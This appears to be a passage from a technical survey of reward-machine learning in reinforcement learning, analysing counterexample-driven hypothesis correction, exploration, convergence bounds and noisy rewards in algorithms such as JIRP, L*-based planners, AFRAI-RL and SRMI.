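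These numbers don't change which policy is best. If the agent wanders forever with an item in hand, its shaped return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and if it finishes immediately the return is 11. Finishing is better by 1, exactly as it is without shaping, because the discounted extras over an episode cancel one another except for −Φ of the starting state, which the agent's choices don't affect. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping of this form preserves the optimal policies for any potential function, including one from a wrong machine. This guarantee covers only the extras, though. If H also predicts the ordinary reward, shaping preserves the policy that is best under H's predictions, even if those predictions are wrong.

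A wrong machine can slow the agent down through shaping. The agent then has to tell a return of 11 from a return of 10, which takes more precise estimates than telling 2 from 1 with the right machine.

Other bonuses lack this guarantee. Toro Icarte and colleagues also describe a hierarchical learner that trains a separate policy for each transition between machine states and gives that policy a bonus for making the transition. If H contains a transition that has no role in the task, the agent trains a policy solely to make that transition.

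### Either the predicted reward or a counterexample

The planner in the office refuted its machine in four steps. In an environment with chance events, a planner may act on an over-prediction for much longer before anything contradicts it, but Rens and colleagues prove that this cannot go on forever. Let π be the best policy for H, and let V be the long-run average reward per step that H predicts for π. Their Theorem 5.1 states that an agent that keeps following π will, with probability 1, either obtain V or find a counterexample.

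The proof begins with the product of H and the environment. Rens and colleagues add a reset action, which takes the agent from any situation back to the start. One reset does not affect a long-run average, so the best average that H allows is the same value, V, from every situation.

Following π leaves the agent no choices, so the product becomes a Markov chain, a set of situations with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. A closed set is a group of situations that the chain can't leave and in which every situation can be reached from every other. A finite Markov chain enters some closed set with probability 1, and from then on the long-run average depends only on that set. No closed set has a predicted average above V, because V is the best possible. If the agent could enter one with a predicted average below V, π would do worse than V overall. So according to H, the agent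 earns an average of V in whichever closed set it enters.

The argument so far covers only predicted rewards. To include real rewards, the proof tracks the states of the environment, the true machine A and H together. The agent doesn't see A's state and chooses its actions based on the other two states. At each step, both machines read the label. They move to their next states if they output the same reward; otherwise, the process moves to a state called CE, for counterexample, and stays there.

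This larger process is also a finite Markov chain, so it also enters a closed set with probability 1. CE is a closed set by itself. In any other closed set, A and H must output the same reward on every step that can occur, because a mismatch would lead to CE and a closed set has no exit. The agent therefore observes the rewards H predicts and moves exactly as it would if H were correct, so its observed average is V. Thus the agent either reaches CE or earns an average of V, which proves the theorem.

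The result depends on several assumptions:

- The agent knows the transition probabilities. If it slips more often than it assumes, it will earn less than V even with the right machine. It will find no counterexample, because the check only compares rewards for labels that actually occurred.
- The agent can reset from anywhere. Without resets, an unlucky step could leave it in a part of the environment where the best average is below V, and the rewards there could still match H.
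- The agent cares about the average reward over an endless run, in which luck evens out. The discounted return of a single run depends on chance, so even an agent with the right machine will not obtain exactly the predicted value.
- The agent sees the true reward at every step, which rules out an agent whose machine never changes because it has no rewards to compare.

The pseudocode in the preprint by Rens and colleagues, taken literally, violates the last of these assumptions. It takes each reward from the product with H, so no trace could ever contradict H. This is presumably a slip, since the accompanying text refers to rewards that the agent experiences.

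### Why the predicted reward may not be the best one

An agent that obtains V can still have a poor policy. Suppose H rewards coffee followed by the office and ignores mail, so the agent always takes the coffee route. If returning to the start takes one step and carries no penalty, the agent earns one reward every 11 steps, an average of 0.091 per step. H predicts these rewards correctly, so the agent never finds a counterexample. The mail route would earn one reward every 7 steps, or 0.143 per step. The agent therefore loses 36% of the available reward even though the theorem holds.

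The loss in this example comes entirely from an under-prediction. Suppose instead that H never predicts less than the environment pays on any attainable label sequence, and that the agent obtains V without finding a counterexample. Then its policy is optimal. H predicts at most V for any other policy, and the environment pays no more than H predicts, so no other policy can earn more than V. Rens and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, though it follows from their theorem in one step. It means that a planner whose machine errs only on the generous side ends up with either a counterexample or an optimal policy. Some over-predictions may survive in H, but only for behaviour that would not beat the agent's policy even at the inflated price. (To deal with machines that predict too little, Rens and colleagues add a target value from a domain expert.)

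### How many wrong machines the agent can try

Each counterexample leads to a new hypothesis, which may over-predict reward elsewhere. How often this can happen depends on the algorithm that infers the automaton.

L\* needs at most as many equivalence queries as the true machine has states, a bound Rens and colleagues take from Angluin. L\* gives two histories separate states only if the same later labels have earned different rewards after them. H therefore never has more states than a minimal true machine, and every counterexample forces L\* to add at least one state. Since the correct machine passes the last query, L\* can propose at most one wrong machine in the coffee-or-mail world, where A has two states.

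The guarantee for JIRP is much weaker, since it comes from the previous section's ceiling of 4,096 two-state tables. Xu and colleagues also prove that successive hypotheses never shrink, but this does not lower the ceiling. Some tables behave identically, for example because the second state is unreachable. Counting each behaviour once leaves 3,136 machines that need both states and 8 that need only one, which reduces the ceiling to 3,144. The number of attempts is usually far smaller, but the proof does not guarantee this, and the ceiling grows quickly. With three states and the same labels and rewards, L\* needs at most three hypotheses, whereas the number of tables is 6⁹, about 10 million.

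*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) studies machines whose transitions test the observed state directly with logical conditions, instead of reading labels. It proves that each new hypothesis still fits every stored counterexample, so the agent cannot make the same over-prediction twice on the same sequence. The agent can still make a very similar one on a slightly different sequence.

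L\* achieves its low bound by asking many membership queries. To answer each one, the agent has to produce a prescribed sequence of labels in an environment where its actions may fail. Storm computes the policy that does so in the fewest expected steps, and the agent resets whenever it observes the wrong label. In a treasure-hunting world, where the agent had to find a map, get equipment or a guide, collect the treasure and sell it, the agent answered 835 membership queries on average. In an office where a robot took requests for mail and doughnuts from two people, it answered 6,060.

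Rens and colleagues also count the counterexamples that the agent found while following its policies. The average was 509 in the treasure-hunting world, although the true machine there has only five states, so L\* should have needed at most five hypotheses. In a third task, on a 5 × 5 grid, they describe a single counterexample, found by random exploration, after which L\* learned a correct machine. Yet they report an average of 248 counterexamples. They do not explain the gap. Perhaps the program counted every contradicting trace and not every new hypothesis. Whatever the reason, the figures can't be used to measure how often an agent has to replace its machine.

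### What it costs to learn by acting

The loop corrects an over-prediction only after the agent has acted on it. In many tasks, this wastes time. The treasure-hunting world deducts 10 for a reset and 0.1 for an ordinary step, and the best policy earns an average of 9.884 per step. If a wrong machine sends the agent on a useless 30-step trip followed by a reset, the deductions total 13, and the agent misses nearly 300 in reward that it could have earned in those 30 steps. An agent that runs long enough will make up this loss, and the loss does not affect the long-run average in Theorem 5.1, because the effect of any finite number of wasted steps vanishes in the limit.

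Some wrong predictions lead to harm that correcting the automaton cannot undo. To explain why rewards depend on history, Rens and colleagues mention the emergency shutdown of a nuclear power plant, which requires a specific sequence of operations to avoid a disaster. Suppose that H leaves out one of these operations, as a small machine easily might. H then predicts the full reward for a shorter procedure, and a planner prefers it because it takes less time. The counterexample that would correct H is the disaster, after which no reset action is available. Membership queries carry the same risk, because L\* may query the reward of any label sequence, including a dangerous one. Rens and colleagues leave how to learn such rewards safely to future work.

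Even when the agent can survive a bad episode, a delayed reward postpones the correction. If H wrongly allows the vehicle in the driving task to go through the first intersection without stopping, the vehicle breaks the rule within a few steps. But the observed and predicted rewards are both 0 until the fixed period ends, which may take 100 time units. When the mismatch appears, the learner can't tell from it which of the many earlier actions was responsible, and may need several more traces to find out.

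An episode that ends before the reward is due produces no counterexample. This is one reason why Xu and colleagues' convergence proof for JIRP requires very long episodes, of at least 2^(|M|+1)·(|A| + 1) − 1 steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of states of the true machine. For the coffee-or-mail world on a 5 × 5 grid, this comes to more than 200 million steps. That is a worst-case figure, but the episodes in their experiments had between 100 and 1,000 steps, so the guarantee assumes episodes far longer than those used in practice.

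Whether a wrong prediction is corrected also depends on the agent's skill. Theorem 5.1 assumes that the agent follows the exact best policy for H, which Storm can compute for a small environment whose probabilities the agent knows. A q-learner only approximates that policy. Suppose H predicts a large reward for completing eight subgoals in order, but the environment gives no reward for doing so. A better optimiser would complete the sequence and refute H. If the q-learner never gets past the fourth subgoal, its return can stay below the predicted value indefinitely without a counterexample, because the check covers only label sequences that the agent has produced. Counterfactual updates can make this worse by repeatedly using the predicted reward to update the q-values of the later automaton states, from which it can spread to the earlier ones. The agent may then spend its episodes working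 towards the eighth subgoal and neglect smaller rewards that it could earn.

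## Rewards the automaton fails to predict

An over-prediction attracts the agent to the label sequences that refute it. The agent tends to miss the sequences that would refute an under-prediction, because it has no reason to try a sequence for which its machine predicts little or no reward.

In the coffee-or-mail world, suppose the agent completes a coffee run and enters the office empty-handed before it ever delivers mail. Of the 256 two-state machines that fit these two traces, one differs from the true machine only in that mail has no effect. If the solver returns this machine, the best policy under it is to fetch coffee, which has a return of 0.387. The mail route would return 0.590, but the machine predicts no reward for it. Every coffee run earns exactly what the machine predicts, so the agent can fetch coffee forever and lose about a third of the available return without finding a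 counterexample.

Picking up the mail on the way to the coffee machine doesn't expose the error. The learned machine stays in v0, so the agent still gets coffee and goes to the office, where the machine correctly predicts a reward of 1 because of the coffee. A bonus for each new label, like the one in DeepSynth, would encourage the agent to collect both items and so leave the error hidden. Only an episode in which the agent takes mail to the office without coffee contradicts the machine. One such episode is enough to correct the error, because every two-state machine that fits the new trace (m o; 0 1) as well as the old ones gives mail the same effect as coffee. The time needed for the correction therefore depends on how long the agent takes to produce such an episode.

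### Exposure probability

The exposure probability p is the probability that one episode under the policy produces a label sequence λ for which H(λ) differs from A(λ), so it depends on both the policy and the hypothesis. If both stay fixed, the first counterexample takes 1/p episodes on average.

Suppose the agent acts at random one time in ten and chooses among four moves. At any step, it then takes a particular non-greedy move with probability 0.1/4 = 0.025. The probability that it follows a path needing four non-greedy moves is at most 0.025⁴, or about one in 2.6 million episodes, and each further non-greedy move makes a path 40 times less likely.

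The number of non-greedy moves can depend on details that have no effect on the return. The coffee machine is two cells east and three cells south of the start, so there are several shortest routes to it. Compare two greedy policies for v0:

- The first moves east or west until it is in the coffee machine's column and then goes south. To deliver mail, the agent needs three non-greedy moves: one north, to reach the mail, and two east, to reach the office. There are three six-step walks of this kind, with a combined chance of about one in 27,000 per episode.
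- The second goes south until it is in the coffee machine's row and then moves east or west. Now the two steps east at the start are non-greedy too, so the agent needs five non-greedy moves. There are nine six-step walks of this kind, with a combined chance of about one in 12 million.

Both greedy policies are worth 0.387. With ten steps per episode, the first agent needs roughly 270,000 steps to discover that mail counts, and the second needs about 120 million.

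Many agents would avoid this trap. A new agent has no preferences and moves at random, so it will probably deliver the mail first because the mail is closer than the coffee. Accidental moves can also help. In the office world of Xu and colleagues, a move slips to each side with probability 0.05, twice the chance of a particular random move here. But neither effect helps much when the unknown reward requires a long sequence of events away from the agent's usual route.

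### Why constant exploration eventually works

Xu and colleagues prove that JIRP eventually finds every error in its learned reward machine that affects the rewards the agent can receive, provided that it never stops exploring and its episodes are long enough. Their proof first shows that the agent eventually tries every possible trajectory that fits in an episode, then that the learner can propose only finitely many wrong machines.

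Lemma 1 shows that if episodes last at least m steps, JIRP will, with probability 1 as the number of episodes grows, produce any given trajectory of at most m steps in which every step has a positive probability under the chosen action. The proof builds the trajectory one step at a time. Whatever the q-values are, the agent picks the required action with probability at least ε divided by the number of actions, and the environment then makes the required move with positive probability. The whole trajectory therefore has probability at least some c > 0 in every episode, so the probability of missing it n times in a row is at most (1 − c)ⁿ, which tends to zero.

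This lower bound is tiny, about one in 4 billion (0.025⁶) for a six-step mail delivery, because the lemma treats every step as random. But the bound doesn't depend on the machine or the q-values, so it still holds after JIRP replaces them.

The proof of Lemma 2 starts from the earlier argument for why relearning must stop, which rests on four observations:

1. Every counterexample makes the sample larger. The current hypothesis fits all the stored traces, so a trace that contradicts it cannot be among them.
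2. The true machine A fits every sample.
3. The hypotheses never get smaller. If the new machine had fewer states than the old one, it would also have fitted the old sample, and the solver would have returned it then.
4. No hypothesis behaves like an earlier one.

The hypotheses can therefore neither outgrow A nor repeat, so JIRP must reach a last one, H\*, and keep it forever.

If episodes are long enough, the last hypothesis H\* agrees with A on every attainable label sequence. Xu and colleagues show that if H\* disagreed with A on any attainable sequence, it would also disagree on one of at most 2^(|M|+1)·(|A| + 1) − 1 labels, the minimum episode length from the previous section. With episodes at least this long, Lemma 1 implies that the agent would produce that sequence with probability 1. The sequence would be a counterexample, so JIRP would replace H\*, which contradicts the assumption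 that H\* is the last hypothesis.

Theorem 1 extends the result from the machine to the policy. After H\* appears, JIRP no longer resets its q-values. The product of H\* and the environment gives every policy the same expected return as the original task, and constant exploration makes the agent keep trying every action in every reachable situation. Under the usual conditions on the learning rate, q-learning then converges to the optimal q-values. The greedy policy for these values is optimal, but the agent still acts at random some of the time and so earns somewhat less.

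### How long the episodes must be

For the 108 cells of the office grid and a four-state machine, the bound on episode length is 2¹⁰⁹ × 5 − 1, or about 3.2 × 10³³ steps. The experiments used episodes of 1,000 steps. The bound is sufficient but not necessary, and it is this large mostly because of how the proof represents the environment.

Xu and colleagues turn each machine into an automaton that reads labels together with rewards and accepts exactly the combinations that the machine would produce. This takes one extra state, for rejected combinations. They also turn the environment into an automaton that accepts exactly the attainable label sequences. This is harder because the same labels may leave the agent in different cells. The standard construction tracks the set of cells where the agent could be, and 108 cells have 2¹⁰⁸ subsets. Combining the environment automaton with each machine's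 automaton gives two automata, with up to 2^|M|·(|H| + 1) and 2^|M|·(|A| + 1) states. By a textbook theorem, two different automata disagree on some sequence shorter than their combined number of states, which gives the bound.

The process that Rens and colleagues use to prove Theorem 5.1 also gives a much shorter episode length, although they do not use it for this. It tracks one actual environment state along with the states of A and H. If a trajectory that ends in a mismatch between A and H passes through the same combination of three states twice, the agent could skip everything in between and still reach the mismatch. The shortest such trajectory therefore never repeats a combination, so its length is at most |M|·|A|·|H|. Since H has no more states than A, this is at most |M|·|A|². For the office grid and a four-state machine, this is 108 × 16 = 1,728 steps. For the coffee-or-mail world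 on a 5 × 5 grid, it is 100 steps instead of more than 200 million. The rest of the convergence proof also works with this length, so episodes of 1,000 steps are much closer to what the theorem needs than the original bound suggests.

A finite depth can also be enough for a learner that observes behaviour instead of rewards. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) assumes that the learner knows how an agent's choices depend on the label sequence so far. If the learner knows this up to a depth determined by the numbers of environment states and machine states, it can recover the reward machine, except for differences it cannot detect from the policy.

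Long episodes solve only part of the problem. They make a refuting sequence possible, but its probability may still be one in 12 million.

### What breaks the guarantee

Many designers reduce ε over time so that the agent eventually stops making random mistakes. Lemma 1 then fails, because a trajectory no longer has the same minimum chance of occurring in every episode. Suppose that ε is 1/n in episode n and that the agent has settled on the first of the two coffee policies by episode 100. The chance that it will ever take one of the three mail walks is then about two in a million, however many episodes it plays. An error that the agent can reach with a single random move would still be exposed, because the sum of 1/n over all episodes is infinite. If reaching the error takes three random moves, it may never be exposed, because the sum of 1/n³ is finite.

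If episodes are too short, Lemma 1 still holds but the last step of Lemma 2 doesn't. In the coffee-or-mail world, an episode of five steps cannot contain a mail delivery, so the agent could play forever and never learn about it.

The proof also fails if the learner does not find a smallest machine, as with state merging. The agent still refutes every wrong machine, because Lemma 1 is unaffected. But the machines may keep growing with the sample, so the learner may never settle on a final hypothesis and the q-values may never converge.

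### What the JIRP experiments tested

Xu and colleagues tested JIRP on driving, on four office tasks and on four crafting tasks in a world modelled on the game *Minecraft*. In the crafting tasks, the agent had to make a plank, a stick, a bow or a bridge. To make the bridge, it had to collect wood, iron and more wood, and then use a factory. The agent could slip sideways when it moved in the office and crafting worlds, while driving had no randomness.

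| Tasks | World | Steps per episode | Episodes between new machines | Steps JIRP needed for an optimal policy | Result of the two other methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving | road map | 100 | 100 | at most 100,000 | almost no reward after up to 2 million steps |
| Office | 9 × 12 grid | 1,000 | 30 | at most 150,000 | 60% of the optimum within 200,000 steps |
| Crafting | 21 × 21 grid | 400 | 30 | at most 400,000 | 50% of the optimum within 600,000 steps |

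The curves average ten runs, and the two other methods are the q-learning and hierarchical learners described earlier. Xu and colleagues added a third comparison for the published version, and they claim on their conference poster that sampling efficiency "can be improved by at least 20 times". In the preprint, only the driving runs were long enough to show an improvement that large.

All these runs used state merging, which Theorem 1 does not cover, so their success suggests only that the missing guarantee rarely matters in small tasks. The driving run that ended with a machine different from the true one still produced a machine that agreed with it on attainable sequences, which is all the theorem guarantees for the exact version.

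The experiments are weaker evidence about hidden under-predictions. As described, each office and crafting task requires one particular sequence of events, with no smaller reward to divert the agent before it completes the sequence. The coffee trap requires two ways to earn a reward, and the agent must find the worse one first. The experiments therefore don't show how often JIRP would settle for the worse one.

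### An expert's estimate of what is possible

A low predicted value can show that the learned automaton is wrong. Rens and colleagues ask a domain expert for a long-run average reward that a good policy can certainly achieve. Whenever L\* produces a new hypothesis automaton, Storm computes the best average V that the hypothesis allows. If V is below the expert value, the hypothesis must under-predict some reward. The agent then ignores the hypothesis and picks actions uniformly at random, including the reset, until it finds a counterexample.

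In the coffee-or-mail world, the best policy under the machine that ignores mail earns only 0.091 per step, while the true optimum is 0.143. An expert value of 0.1 is higher than 0.091, so the agent rejects the coffee policy before using it. On each attempt from the start, a random walker that also has a reset action has a 9/5⁶ chance, about one in 1,700, of taking one of the nine six-step mail walks. Longer walks add to this chance. The random walker therefore finds the error much sooner than an agent that has settled on coffee.

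Lemma 5.1 guarantees that this search succeeds if the hypothesis is not equivalent to the true machine. The proof again tracks the environment and both machines together. The agent can reset from anywhere, so it can always return to the start and from there get to any reachable combination of states. If some combination leads to a mismatch, the agent has a positive chance of reaching it from wherever it is, so it eventually will.

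By Theorem 5.2, if the expert value is no higher than the true optimum, the agent will with probability 1 learn a hypothesis whose V is at least the expert value. This takes at most as many rounds of random search as the true machine has states, because L\* never needs more hypotheses than that. By Theorem 5.1, the agent then either earns V or finds another counterexample, so it eventually earns at least the expert value.

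In the 5 × 5 grid task from the previous section, the expert value of 0.15 triggered the successful random search because the first hypothesis allowed an average below that value.

An under-prediction that leaves V above the expert value goes unnoticed. In the coffee-or-mail world, an expert value of 0.09 would let the agent fetch coffee forever. The expert values in the experiments were 9, 0.3 and 0.15, and the true optima were 9.884, 0.383 and 0.1624, so the agent could have lost up to 9%, 22% or 8% of the optimum without starting a search. Rens and colleagues could compute these optima because they had written the true machines, whereas an expert facing a new task would have to guess. Guessing too high is worse than guessing cautiously, since the agent would keep searching at random even with the correct machine.

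Lemma 5.1 guarantees that the search succeeds but sets no time limit, and the agent can also lose a lot of reward while searching. In the treasure-hunting world, the agent has seven ordinary actions and the reset, so a random agent resets every eight steps on average. With a penalty of 10 per reset and 0.1 per uneventful step, it loses about 1.3 per step, apart from any rewards it happens to find. The frequent resets also make long sequences unlikely. Fewer than 2% of attempts last 30 steps, and the agent may have to find a map, a guide, the treasure and a trader in that order.

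### Testing sequences the agent would not choose

The membership queries of L\* are a more systematic way to look for unpredicted rewards, because they can cover sequences the current policy would never produce.

The coffee-or-mail world shows why this helps. The usual version of L\* for machines with outputs first tests each of the three labels from the initial state, then all nine sequences of two labels. One of these is mail followed by the office, which earns 0 and then 1. L\* therefore learns that mail matters before it builds its first hypothesis, and the coffee trap never arises.

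L\* does not test every sequence of labels, though. Suppose that mail earns a reward only if the agent stamps it before taking it to the office. After the agent picks up mail, any one next label earns 0, just as it does at the start, so L\* treats picking up mail as having no effect. Testing the stamp followed by the office would reveal the difference, but nothing prompts L\* to run that test until a counterexample shows that the automaton is wrong. If coffee still earns a reward, the agent can again keep collecting that reward and never find the counterexample.

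Rens and colleagues' agent can plan how to answer queries because it knows the transition probabilities, but most agents do not. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020), several of whom also developed JIRP, address this case in *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*. Their algorithm, AFRAI-RL, learns by trial and error how to answer queries. It keeps one set of q-values for the current hypothesis, much as JIRP does, and a second set, learned from artificial rewards, for answering queries.

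A query in AFRAI-RL specifies both labels and rewards, for example "can the labels m, o earn the rewards 0, 1?" The algorithm turns the query into a chain-shaped machine that gives a reward of 1 each time the next requested label occurs. An agent that maximises these rewards will pick up mail (m) and then go to the office (o). The answer is yes if the agent produces the requested trace, and no if it observes the same labels with different rewards. If neither happens within C episodes (500 in the experiments), the algorithm records a provisional no, which it corrects if the trace appears later.

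An agent can earn the full artificial reward without answering the query, because the chain ignores any label other than the next one it needs. For example, when the query is about m and o, an agent that picks up mail, then coffee, and then enters the office still receives the full reward.

Xu, Wu and colleagues compared AFRAI-RL with the SAT version of JIRP, LRM and PPO2. PPO2 is a standard neural-network method, and they gave it a history of past states. In the office tasks, the letters a, b and c stand for places to visit in order.

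| Task | Steps allowed | AFRAI-RL optimal after about | JIRP with SAT optimal after about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office: a, b, a, c | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | not within the limit |
| Office: b, c, a, then the same again | 2,000,000 | 1,800,000 | not within the limit |
| Office: c, b, a, b, c, a | 6,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 4,500,000 |
| Crafting: hammer | 400,000 | 190,000 | not within the limit |
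| Crafting: spear | 250,000 | 170,000 | not within the limit |

LRM and PPO2 did not reach an optimal policy in any of the five tasks. The paper describes AFRAI-RL as at worst 88.8% faster than any other method. That figure appears to be the ratio of 4.0 to 4.5 million steps, so AFRAI-RL needed about 11% fewer steps. Its advantage in the other four tasks is probably larger, but some of the step limits were short. JIRP took 4.5 million steps on the third task, so it might have finished the spear if it had been given more than 250,000. The comparison also leaves out the state-merging version of JIRP. Like the earlier experiments, each task requires one fixed sequence, so the tasks test how quickly a learner finds a distant reward, not whether it gives up a mediocre reward for a better one.

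AFRAI-RL needs no transition probabilities or expert value, but it does need the set of possible reward values, because its queries include them. The queries also take time away from earning rewards. In the longer office tasks, where an episode has 800 steps, one query that the agent cannot answer may take 500 episodes, or 400,000 steps.

The provisional answers can create new under-predictions. If the agent fails to deliver mail within 500 episodes, the algorithm records that the labels m, o do not earn 0, 1, although they do. It will correct the entry only if the agent later delivers mail, and the resulting hypothesis gives the agent no reason to try. After the queries are complete, the agent again follows its hypothesis with occasional random moves, so its exposure probability can be as low as in JIRP. The convergence theorem for AFRAI-RL relies on the same constant exploration and has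 the same bound on episode length.

### Optimism about what is untried

In ordinary reinforcement learning, Brafman and Tennenholtz's R-max algorithm offers another remedy for unknown rewards. It assumes that every action it has not tried enough leads to the highest possible reward. The agent therefore sets out to try everything, and its estimates fall to realistic levels as it learns.

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) combines R-max with learned automata and finds that the optimism encourages "state-action exploration, not trace exploration". For example, if the hypothesis ignores mail, the agent is in v0 whether or not it has mail. Once it has entered the office empty-handed and received nothing, R-max treats that action in v0 as known and stops encouraging the agent to try it, even though the agent has never tried it with mail. Because the reward may depend on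 history, the paper modifies R-max so that the agent does not update its reward estimate the first time it observes the result of an action in a state. The agent also takes some random actions. Both changes give it another chance to try the action after a different history, but neither determines which history it should try.

Applying optimism to the automaton would address the problem more directly. Suppose the designer knows the possible rewards and an upper limit N on the number of states of the true machine. The learner then considers all machines with at most N states that fit the sample, and chooses the one with the highest V, the best long-run average reward that a machine allows. The true machine is one of the candidates, so V is at least as high as the true optimum. By Theorem 5.1, the agent then either earns V, in which case its policy is optimal, or finds a counterexample. There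 are finitely many candidates, so the counterexamples eventually stop. An under-prediction could remain only if it did not lower the agent's long-run average reward.

None of the learners described so far chooses its hypothesis in this way, and doing so would have serious drawbacks. The learner would need the transition probabilities, and it would have to solve a planning problem for a huge number of candidates or find a way to avoid doing so. It would also replace hidden under-predictions with a long series of over-predictions. After the first two traces in the coffee-or-mail world, for instance, it might choose a machine that gives a reward every time the agent picks up mail, and the agent would have to try this to find out that it is false. Such trials are harmless in an office, but in a task where a wrong sequence causes damage, an optimistic learner would seek out untested sequences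 because it has no evidence against them.

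## Noisy rewards and unreliable event detection

A mispredicted reward proves the hypothesis wrong only if the same labels always earn the same rewards and the agent detects every event correctly. If rewards are noisy or sensors are faulty, the mismatch may also be an accident, so the learner has to decide how much disagreement to tolerate.

Suppose a delivery in the coffee-or-mail world earns a random amount between 0.8 and 1.2 instead of exactly 1. The agent takes the six-step mail route twice and records the labels ∅, ∅, m, ∅, ∅, o both times, but it earns 0.93 on the first run and 1.08 on the second. A deterministic machine outputs only one reward sequence for each label sequence, so no machine of any size fits both traces. JIRP's solver therefore keeps trying machines with more states, starting from one, and never finds one that fits.

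If the second run includes a two-step detour after the mail, the label sequences differ and a machine can fit both. It needs three states to count the empty labels, because any two-state machine is in the same state after two empty labels as after four. The true machine has two states, and the third state only records which delivery happened to earn more.

Detection errors cause the same problem even when the rewards are exact. If the sensor misses the mail on a successful run, the agent records five empty labels, then o, and a reward of 1. An agent that reaches the office in six steps without the mail records the same labels but a reward of 0.

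### Machines that output distributions

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* addresses noisy rewards. A stochastic reward machine has deterministic transitions, like an ordinary reward machine, but its output σ(v, ℓ) is one of a finite set of probability distributions, from which the environment draws the reward. In the noisy office, σ(v1, o) is the uniform distribution on [0.8, 1.2], and every other output is 0 with certainty. Two machines whose outputs have the same means on every label sequence have the same optimal policies, so the learner does not need the exact distributions.

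The paper's algorithm, Stochastic Reward Machine Inference (SRMI), must be given a noise bound ε_c, which is half the width of the widest distribution (0.2 here). A trace is a counterexample if any reward in it differs from the mean the hypothesis predicts by more than ε_c. Rewards never differ from their true means by that much (the basic version assumes symmetric noise), so a single counterexample still proves that the hypothesis is wrong.

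The error may lie only in a mean, so SRMI first tries to change the outputs while keeping the states and transitions. This works if, for every state and label, the observed rewards in the sample span at most 2ε_c, or 0.4 in the office. Suppose the hypothesis has one state and a mean of 0.93 for entering the office. A delivery that earns 1.15 contradicts it, but the two rewards are only 0.22 apart, so a new mean can cover both. If an empty-handed visit earns 0, however, no mean is within 0.2 of both 0 and 0.93, so SRMI infers a new structure, starting from one state as JIRP does. SRMI's formula contains an unknown mean o(v, ℓ) for each state and label and requires |o(v, ℓ) − r| ≤ ε_c for each observed reward r.

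After either repair, SRMI sets each mean to the midpoint between the smallest and largest rewards it has observed for that state and label. It avoids the average because an average can lie more than ε_c from an extreme reward. For asymmetric noise, it keeps a second copy of the machine that stores averages instead, and the agent uses this copy for q-learning.

The convergence theorem states that SRMI with constant exploration converges to a machine with the same means as the true one. If its episodes are long enough, SRMI eventually settles on one structure, for much the same reasons as JIRP. After that, extreme rewards keep contradicting slightly wrong means, and each contradiction improves the midpoints.

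The paper concludes that the policy converges too, but its pseudocode resets all the q-values after every counterexample, including those that only shift a mean. The proof relies on infinitely many such counterexamples, so the resets never stop. This is probably a minor problem with uniform noise. After n deliveries, the midpoint's error is typically proportional to 1/n, so the wait for the next contradiction grows roughly in proportion to n.

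The paper tests SRMI in two environments, with ten runs for each algorithm. In Mining, the agent must find equipment, dig up gold or platinum and take it to a market while avoiding traps. The conference version of *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* gives the prices as uniform on [0.8, 1.2] for one ore and [0.9, 1.3] for the other, but its text and its worked example assign these ranges to opposite ores. SRMI reached the optimal reward of about 1 sooner than a baseline that replayed the path of each counterexample 20 times and averaged the rewards. JIRP timed out while inferring larger and larger machines.

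In Harvest, the agent must plant, water, harvest and sell in that order, and the reward depends on the state of the crop at harvest. Each label records the entire transition, so the agent rarely sees the same trajectory twice. SRMI learned the optimal policy. The baseline got stuck trying to collect five replays of a trajectory, and JIRP timed out again. All three did equally well in noise-free versions of both environments.

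Noise also slows the correction of under-predictions. Suppose the Mining agent has settled on the cheaper ore and seen prices close to 0.8, and its machine treats both ores alike. A delivery of the more expensive ore reveals the difference only if it earns more than about 1.2, which happens one time in four. The agent therefore needs four accidental deliveries on average, whereas one would be enough without noise.

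Dohmen and colleagues (2022) put the randomness in the transitions instead. Parac and colleagues describe their method as an adaptation of L\* that learns probabilistic reward machines, in which the same state and label can lead to different next states. This matters when a random outcome affects later rewards. If the coffee machine sometimes leaves the cup empty, an agent with an empty cup earns 0 however often it enters the office. A probabilistic reward machine can represent this with a random transition to a "full cup" or "empty cup" state, whereas a stochastic reward machine cannot, because it draws a new reward at each visit.

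### Errors smaller than the noise bound

SRMI's theorem assumes that if two output distributions both fit in a single interval of width 2ε_c, they have the same mean. Without this assumption, the noise tolerance can hide a real difference between the means.

Suppose a plant is one step from the start of the noisy office. The first watering in an episode earns exactly 0.36, and later ones earn 0. In an office without noise, JIRP would find a counterexample at the second watering if its machine rewarded every watering. With ε_c = 0.2, the rewards 0 and 0.36 fit in one interval, so SRMI can keep a machine that does not remember the first watering and predicts a mean reward of 0.18 for every watering.

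An SRMI agent will exploit this machine. Its q-learning uses rewards drawn from the machine for every automaton state, including the current one, so the observed zeros never directly affect the q-values. Under the machine's rewards, stepping on and off the plant forever is worth 0.18/(1 − 0.81), about 0.95, while delivering the mail is worth 0.59. The agent therefore waters the plant until the episode ends and earns 0.36. Watering once and then delivering the mail would earn 0.84. Every observed reward is within 0.2 of its prediction, so no counterexample appears.

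The same tolerance weakens the theorem of Rens and colleagues about agents that plan with their hypothesis. If a match means only "within ε_c", the planner is guaranteed either to find a counterexample or to earn a long-run average reward of at least V − ε_c. The best average reward in the coffee-or-mail world is about 0.14 per step, so a tolerance of 0.2 makes the guarantee empty.

### From sensor readings to weighted examples

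Bounds on the rewards do not help with sensor errors, since one missed event can turn a predicted 0 into an observed 1. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM, a learner designed for such errors. Prob-IRM builds on ISA and assumes that the environment reveals without error whether an episode has reached the goal, hit a dead end or remained unfinished, so only the events in between are uncertain. Parać and colleagues extended it to continuous environments in 2026.

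Each event has a sensor with a known sensitivity (the chance that it fires when the event occurs) and specificity (the chance that it stays silent when the event does not occur). Bayes' rule turns each reading into a probability that the event occurred. In one example, two of the 108 cells in an office grid have a coffee machine, and the coffee sensor's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.99. When the sensor fires, the probability of coffee is only 0.65, because the other 106 cells produce false alarms.

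The agent then keeps a belief, which is a probability for each automaton state. To update it, the agent multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of each possible label, and adds the product to the new probability of the state that the label leads to. After the coffee reading above, the belief is about 0.65 for "has coffee" and 0.35 for the start state. The policy is a neural network, trained with PPO, that takes the agent's observation and this belief as inputs.

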